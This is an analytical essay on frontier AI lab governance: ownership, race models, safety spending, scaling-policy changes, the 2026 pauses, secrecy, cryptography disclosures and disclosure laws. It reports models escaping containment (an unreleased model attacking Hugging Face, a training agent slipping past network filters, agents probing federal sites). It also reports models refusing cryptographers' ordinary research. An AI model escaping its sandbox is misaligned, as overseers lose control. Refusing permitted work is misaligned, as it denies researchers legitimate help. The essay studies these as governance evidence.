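The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a model that would spread ownership much further, with people and governments all over the world able to buy shares in one or more AGI companies. The host government would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. A single country's holdings might be capped at, say, 20%. Shares with more votes could be reserved for citizens of countries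 that accept common rules on responsible AI.

Part of Bostrom's case is that existing property law may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI. Foreign rivals who owned part of the leading company would also have less reason to seize it or race against it. He acknowledges that poor people could buy few shares, but thinks they would have even less influence over an American government project.

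To compare the two, he uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned an AGI project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be:

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

On this measure open investment is slightly more equal, even before governments tax the profits and spend them on people who own no shares.

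The coefficient measures who gets the profits, but Anthropic's listing shows how completely a company can separate profits from control. Anthropic already resembles Bostrom's model in that it is a listed public benefit corporation with foreign shareholders and a special share for its founders. Yet the public can buy a large part of the company and still cannot change any of its policies. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely distributed too, but founders have little reason to agree to that.

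He also suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission. In Delaware they would first have to buy shares, but $2 million worth is enough if the company is listed, and a government could easily afford that. They would then face the same deferential courts as any other shareholder.

Wide ownership could make safety rules harder to pass. If hundreds of millions of people had AGI shares in their pensions, a government that halted a training run would reduce its own voters' savings. Bostrom expects shareholders to care about more than profit, because AGI could deeply affect the rest of their lives. Pension savers have good reason to fear a catastrophe, but most own shares through funds that vote on their behalf, and at Anthropic even those funds would be outvoted.

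## Does competition for money and chips reduce safety work?

Investors can affect a lab's safety work without having votes. If managers believe that a slower lab will lose customers, funding and chips to a faster one, they may take more risk without anyone telling them to. Economists have long used simple game-theory models to work out when rivals take risks that none of them wants.

### A race between two labs

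Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. At equal speeds each has a half chance of winning, and a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. Disaster follows 20% of fast wins and 2% of careful wins, and it costs each lab 100, whichever lab caused it. If one lab is fast and the other careful, the chance of disaster is:

80% × 20% + 20% × 2% = 16.4%

The fast lab's expected payoff is then 80 − 16.4 = 63.6, and the careful lab's is 20 − 16.4 = 3.6. The table lists lab A's payoff first.

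| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 48, 48 | 3.6, 63.6 |
| Lab A is fast | 63.6, 3.6 | 30, 30 |

A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and expect 30 each, although they would expect 48 each if both were careful.

This changes if each lab would lose 300 in a disaster. Two careful labs then expect to gain 44 each, and a lab that switches to going fast expects only 30.8, so mutual care is stable. Mutual speed is also stable, because two fast labs expect to lose 10 each, while a lab that slowed down alone would expect to lose 29.2. Each lab's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. With these odds, mutual care is stable when each lab's loss from a disaster is above about 208, and mutual speed remains stable until that loss exceeds about 833.

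Debt can make the race worse, but only if the losing lab can't repay it. Suppose the disaster costs 300 and the losing lab also goes bankrupt, at a further cost of 50. If both labs were careful, each would expect a payoff of 19, but a lab that stopped being careful would expect 20.8, so mutual care would no longer be stable. A debt that the lab could repay whether it won or lost would make no difference, because it would lower every payoff by the same amount.

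The game has one race and one winner, whereas real labs release many models, watch each other and can change course after a small accident. It also assumes that safety work always slows a lab down, though some of it makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Finally, it leaves out the public, for whom a 2% chance of disaster might be far too high even if it suited both labs.

### More rivals and more information

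*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

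If no team knows how skilled anyone is, a small cut in safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80% chance. If the two teams each valued the other's success half as much as their own, they would choose complete safety.

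Information about the teams' skill can make the race more dangerous. For two fierce rivals with *μ* = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any skill levels, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions, which it wouldn't have if it knew nothing about either team's skill.

On this reasoning, some of the financial ties between AI companies could make the race safer. Google owns more than 13% of Anthropic, so it has less to lose if Anthropic wins. But in the model, the first team to finish gains a decisive advantage, and teams can't learn from smaller failures along the way. Those assumptions fit a sudden arrival of AGI much better than today's market, in which several labs sell similar AI models.

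### A common rule and one lab's restraint

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster rival labs would develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, which makes models more powerful. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

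A lab in this model delays by another month only if that lowers the total hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures the cost of waiting. *κ* is how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With Gan's numbers, this comes to:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

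If a rule bound all three labs, a month's delay would be worth accepting for a safety gain of only 0.25%. A racing lab would require a gain 33 times as large, partly because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, but mostly because the delay would lower its chance of winning and raise its rivals' chances.

| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
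|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of three labs slows to the common-rule pace | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which sets up audits but does not limit speed. If every lab raised its safety share to 25%, the labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4.1%.

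These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% and the 18 months are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, then calculated how much a lead must matter to produce that result, so the model can't be evidence that real labs race this hard. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest for the prize explains a smaller part of the difference. If the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes the three labs settle on the assumed 50%.

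The model also leaves out the labs' lenders, compute contracts and income from customers. A real lab might slow down to keep its customers, or speed up to attract the next round of funding.

### How much goes to safety?

The 5% safety share in Gan's model is an assumption, and real figures are scarce. The best-known promise is OpenAI's from July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI has since disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Even if it kept the promise in full, the pledged compute would have amounted to only about:

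20% × 0.2 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 2%

of its capacity at the end of 2025. The team that was supposed to get the compute doesn't seem to have had even that. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team. By comparison, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called that same month for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

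In August 2026 OpenAI introduced new monitoring of its models that adds a compute overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This overhead probably applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, not to all of its compute. It is still substantial, and unlike a research pledge, it recurs whenever the monitored systems run.

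Spending on safety is hard to measure, and so is the number of safety staff. Anthropic's accounts separate research from serving customers, but not safety from capability. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, about 60% of the company's compute spending in 2025 went on research and training. Safety and capability work also overlap, since work that makes a model follow instructions better can make it both safer and more useful.

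In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan asks where extra compute for safety should come from. In the starting case, capability research gets 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. Raising safety's share to 14.8% by taking compute from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Using more of the safety compute early, with more than a third of all compute going to safety at the start, lowers it to about 51%, because knowledge gained early helps with every later model.

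A lab can take compute for safety work from customers, which means giving up revenue it may need for its minimum payments, or from capability research, which delays its next model. In Gan's calculations, taking it from capability research causes a smaller loss of services to customers once that research uses more than about 64% of compute. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. But Gan's calculations assume a regulator who doesn't care which lab wins, so a lab that fears its rivals could still prefer to take compute from customers.

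Outside graders look at policies and published practices because they can't see the companies' budgets. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute favours much stricter regulation than the labs do and gives credit for disclosure, so its grades are at best a rough guide to how safe the models are.

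### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The labs' published safety policies give clearer evidence, because anyone can compare the versions. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks acceptable.

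Anthropic dropped that general commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay development, depending on what its competitors do. The first two rows below concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that have dramatically sped up AI progress.

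| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
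| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row is the dangerous case in race models, and it is where Anthropic has promised least. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

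Gan's race model gives this argument only partial support. In the model, one lab's restraint achieves only 27% of what a common rule would, but it still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. The model can't fully test Anthropic's claim because its labs are equally careful except in how fast they move. If a pause sent a careful lab's customers and researchers to a careless one, it could do less good than Gan calculates, or even some harm.

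The rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also added regular public risk reports. Outside experts must review some of them, and the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors can request a review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, but this is a weaker commitment than a requirement to pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

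OpenAI had already made some of its requirements depend on rivals. Its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, limited both development and deployment based on a model's level of risk, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* kept such limits. OpenAI would not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a "Critical" model needed safeguards even during development. But *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* noted that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

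Google DeepMind similarly said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. If every lab loosens its rules when a rival does, one careless lab can weaken the rules at all of them.

Testing has also come under pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for preparedness at OpenAI, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but they can miss dangerous abilities that appear only after people have worked with a model for a long time.

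### The pauses of 2026

The labs' conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that competition does not always override safety. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra, and it slowed the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Shortly before, during a test of its hacking abilities, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had reached outside systems and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). Axios put the pause at two weeks.

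OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical, the first time the company had given any model that rating. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, so a rule it had written in advance seems to have had some effect in this case.

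The second pause followed another failure. On 20 September an agent in training, meant to see only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the wider halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI acted without a government order, and that week Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

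OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing it.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively, but the harm is hard to estimate from outside. The pause lasted eleven days at most, about 3% of a year, and OpenAI could in principle have used some of the idle chips for customers. A permanent 20% overhead for monitoring could easily do more harm. Both pauses also came after OpenAI's systems had caused trouble outside the company, when another breach could have driven away customers and brought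 tougher regulation. They suggest that a lab will stop after a frightening incident. It is less clear whether a lab would stop for a danger that had not yet embarrassed it, although the Astra slowdown is a good sign.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of precaution. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that it would last at least six weeks and said no incident had prompted it. The company will not start pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model until January. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

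The six-week delay probably gains very little time. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic in the meantime, and its rivals don't have to wait. The delay may matter more as a precedent, since Anthropic had only just listed its shares.

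### Reputation, liability and customers

Safety can also be profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The firms pay for accidents like bad legal advice, so they want safer AI. Each firm tends to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Very strong competition can instead reduce safety investment by leaving the firms with less money to invest.

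The provider may still invest too little. Suppose extra safety training costs it $6 million and saves ten agencies $1 million each. If it can recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it would get back $5 million, so it doesn't do the training, even though it and the agencies together would gain $4 million. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards and fines for accidents can raise safety, though a very strict standard might drive the provider out of the market.

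Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and has only one provider, so it can't show how competition among labs affects safety work. But it helps explain which kinds of safety customers will pay for. A bank will pay for an AI model that doesn't leak its data. It has much less reason to pay more for a lower chance of a worldwide disaster, because it would get nearly the same protection if only other customers paid.

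Liability has already changed products. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. New laws also put pressure on companies. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May explaining how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union.

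For the largest risks, however, the damage could exceed what a company is able to pay. If a disaster did $10 trillion of damage and the lab responsible was worth $1 trillion, its shareholders could lose at most a tenth of the damage. In the two-lab game, both labs took care only if a disaster would cost each of them at least about twice the prize. If the prize makes up most of a lab's value, its shareholders can't lose that much money. Managers and shareholders also have a real reason to be careful because they want to protect their own lives, but that reason doesn't appear in a company's accounts.

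### Did the money cause it?

Anthropic named competition as a reason for changing its policy, which suggests that rivalry weakened that commitment. It is much harder to show that funding did. Anthropic changed the policy in the same month as a large funding round, and investors might have disliked a promise to stop training. But three days after the change, the company refused the Pentagon's terms, at the risk of losing billions in revenue. If financial pressure had determined both decisions, Anthropic would probably have accepted those terms.

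Anthropic might have needed to rewrite its 2023 policy even if it had no investors. It had become harder for the company to tell whether its models had crossed the policy's thresholds, and no government had required its rivals to adopt similar rules.

Google and Meta received lower safety grades than OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2025, even though they can pay for AI development largely from their other businesses. If dependence on outside money were the main problem, their grades should have been higher. Five companies are too few to settle the matter, and OpenAI and Anthropic attracted people worried about AI risk from the start. Still, the comparison suggests that fear of falling behind, which can also affect a company with no lenders, matters more than debt or investors' demands.

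Outside funding may still speed up the race for every lab. Without it, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have bought enough compute to keep up with Google, and in Gan's model, having fewer labs reduces the pressure to hurry. Showing that funding changed a particular decision would require internal records of what managers knew about a risk and how they expected a delay to affect their next funding payment.

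## What does the arrangement keep secret, and what does it bring into the open?

Most of the records that could show whether money changed a safety decision are inside the labs, and a lab may have good reasons to keep them there. Its motive could be to protect an advantage over competitors, prevent theft, do what its government wants or hide a mistake. Outsiders have a hard time telling these motives apart because a company can describe any of them as security.

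### Four reasons for secrecy

When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and how the company had assembled the training data. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

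Labs also keep whole models private. OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results that it said an internal model had produced, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. The results showed what the model could do but gave competitors little information about how OpenAI had built it. A lab can use such a model in its own research for months before anyone outside the lab can test it.

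The fear of theft is well founded. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's secrets about AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China. A thief who took a finished model's trained parameters would gain even more, because they could run the model without paying to train it.

Fear of embarrassment is harder to prove as a motive for secrecy. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told the staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual. Once OpenAI had closed the gap, an announcement would have given thieves little help, but it would have shown customers and investors that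 the company's security was weak.

OpenAI has sometimes been more candid. In August 2026 it admitted in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from hacking Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The hack was already public and the victim was another company, but OpenAI didn't have to volunteer the criticism.

Governments have their own reasons for wanting secrecy. They may want to stop enemies from using a discovery, or to use it themselves.

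| Reason for secrecy | What the company needs to hide | Whom it could still tell | When the need ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | Training methods, costs, plans | Regulators and auditors bound to secrecy | When competitors catch up |
| Security against theft | Anything that helps a thief break in or copy a model | Regulators, auditors and affected customers | When the company has fixed the weakness, or the model is out of date |
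| The state's interest | Discoveries with military or intelligence uses | Officials and cleared staff | When the government agrees, or others make the same discovery |
| Embarrassment or liability | Mistakes, and how long they lasted | Its own lawyers | Possibly never |

A company that cites security as its reason for withholding information should be able to explain how that information would help an attacker. Details of an unrepaired flaw would, but the number of people working on safety usually wouldn't. Another test is whether the company will show the information to a confidential checker, who can find mistakes without revealing trade secrets. An early example will be how much access the labs give the outside auditors they promised to hire under the White House accord. If a lab publishes detailed accounts of its successes but withholds similar details of its failures, security is probably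 not the whole reason.

### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

The late 2026 dispute over cryptography involved most of these motives. Much of the internet's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. RSA-2048, a widely used system, relies on the same difficulty with 617-digit numbers, while elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. A mathematical shortcut for either problem could let an attacker read private messages without finding a software flaw.

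Anthropic could publish some discoveries of this kind freely. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. The attacks affected no system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk.

But the labs were also making progress against cryptography that people do use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had been talking privately with the Trump administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's AI testing centre that the work was moving faster than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared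 that China might steal the work.

All three labs paused at the NSA's request, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

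On 2 December the NSA, citing private disclosures by AI companies, publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers. The same day, the agency and two other US government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published papers on attacks against a different kind of cryptography, which probably added to the confusion.

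Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics itself. The companies wrote that their findings did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they did not mention a pause.

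Other details came from officials and the press. Faisal relays a Financial Times report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid".

Withholding the methods is easy to justify, because an attacker could use them. Saying nothing at all would also have been dangerous. According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. Data is at risk if:

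years it must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until an attack works

If a hospital must keep records private for ten years and needs three years to replace its encryption, some of those records are at risk from any attack that arrives within 13 years. The hospital can't start the replacement in time if nobody tells it about the problem.

The secrecy about dates is harder to explain. An attacker would learn little from the dates about how to repeat the work, though they might reveal how fast the models are improving. They would also show how long the labs and the government had known about the weaknesses before warning anyone. The NSA has mixed interests too, because it breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. There is no public evidence that it has exploited these discoveries, and its call for a fast upgrade suggests that it put defence first.

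### Should the research stop?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She thinks labs should coordinate with the government before they disclose a flaw in a system people use, especially if engineers need time to repair it. But people can trust a system only after others have tried hard to break it, and she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field, but many academic cryptographers without one would make the same argument.

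The likely timing supports her. Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best public models. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after their statement, and many other organisations will take longer. A pause at three American labs may therefore protect systems for only part of the time they need. But the labs' unreleased models are probably further ahead, and a few extra months would still help defenders.

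By early December, the NSA was considering stricter rules, according to The Jerusalem Post. These might require people in the industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the NSA denied slowing AI.

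At about the same time, Anthropic barred all its customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), the company expects the change to affect less than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models. That could still be a large share of cryptographers' work. If cryptography research made up 0.01% of sessions, the new safeguards could affect up to 60% of it.

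Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, writes that models were already refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary research. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers get none. He wrote his angry essay before the scope of the rules was clear, but Anthropic concedes that the safeguards may block some legitimate mathematics.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He approves of the government's handling of the encryption problem but compares its vetting of models to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, some of the strongest oversight of American labs happens in secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model for safety, intelligence or political reasons.

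### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model was so much better at hacking than earlier models that it would be offered only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers got a similar tool.

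Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. Anthropic's security reason therefore looks sound, though defenders may have gained less from early access than the company hoped.

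The partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, which all supply Anthropic and now own shares in it. There is a good innocent explanation for choosing them, since much of the world's computing runs on their products. But companies that relied on less common software had to wait, and most independent researchers couldn't test Anthropic's claims.

In September, OpenAI similarly let only trusted testers use the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both labs as trying to reassure governments about risk while convincing investors that their businesses were growing fast. A restricted release can help with both, since it shows caution and suggests that the product is unusually powerful.

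### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures secrecy more broadly. The December 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator a company meets. The indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Some companies submitted information about themselves, and the researchers searched public documents for the others.

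The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Nine companies appeared in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Average of the nine | 55 | 49 |

The overall average fell mostly because the researchers graded a different set of companies. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, while the five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63. The nine companies graded both times fell by only six points on average.

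However, IBM's large gain hides a decline among the companies at the centre of frontier development. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored lower than before, and their average fell from about 50 to 38. Changes to the indicators between editions may explain some of that fall.

The index has other limits. It gives every indicator the same weight and rewards a company for disclosing something even if the information reflects badly on it. IBM doesn't compete to train the most capable models, so it has less to lose by explaining its methods. The index also grades companies on their main released models, so a lab could get a good score while disclosing very little about a stronger model it uses internally.

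### Exit agreements and whistleblowers

OpenAI used to restrict what people could say after they left. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

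OpenAI dropped the practice within days of the report. It told former employees that it would not take away their shares, and it released them from the promise unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. It kept its confidentiality rules, and that October it published a policy on how staff could raise concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns.

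Former employees can now criticise OpenAI's priorities without risking their shares, but they may still break a contract by revealing a test result or a planned model. Whistleblower laws make some exceptions. American securities rules, for example, bar companies from stopping anyone from reporting possible violations to the SEC. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's earlier agreements had discouraged such reports.

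California's frontier AI law, SB 53, added protection for reporting dangers that may not involve a crime. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has less protection unless they also suspect that the company has broken a law.

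### Disclosure laws

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |
| SB 53's whistleblower section | Companies may not retaliate against covered employees, and large developers need an anonymous internal channel | Contractors, most other staff, and disclosures to the press |
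| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Special protection for whistleblowers |
| US stock market rules | Audited accounts, important contracts, main risks, and reports of serious hacks | Unlisted companies, and safety problems that don't matter to investors |

SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, which the transparency index mostly leaves out. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency agency a summary of any catastrophic risk from this use, but the public can't read these summaries.

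The law defines a critical incident narrowly. A company has to report the theft of a model's parameters, or a loss of control over a model, only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody, so OpenAI may well have had no duty to report it under this law.

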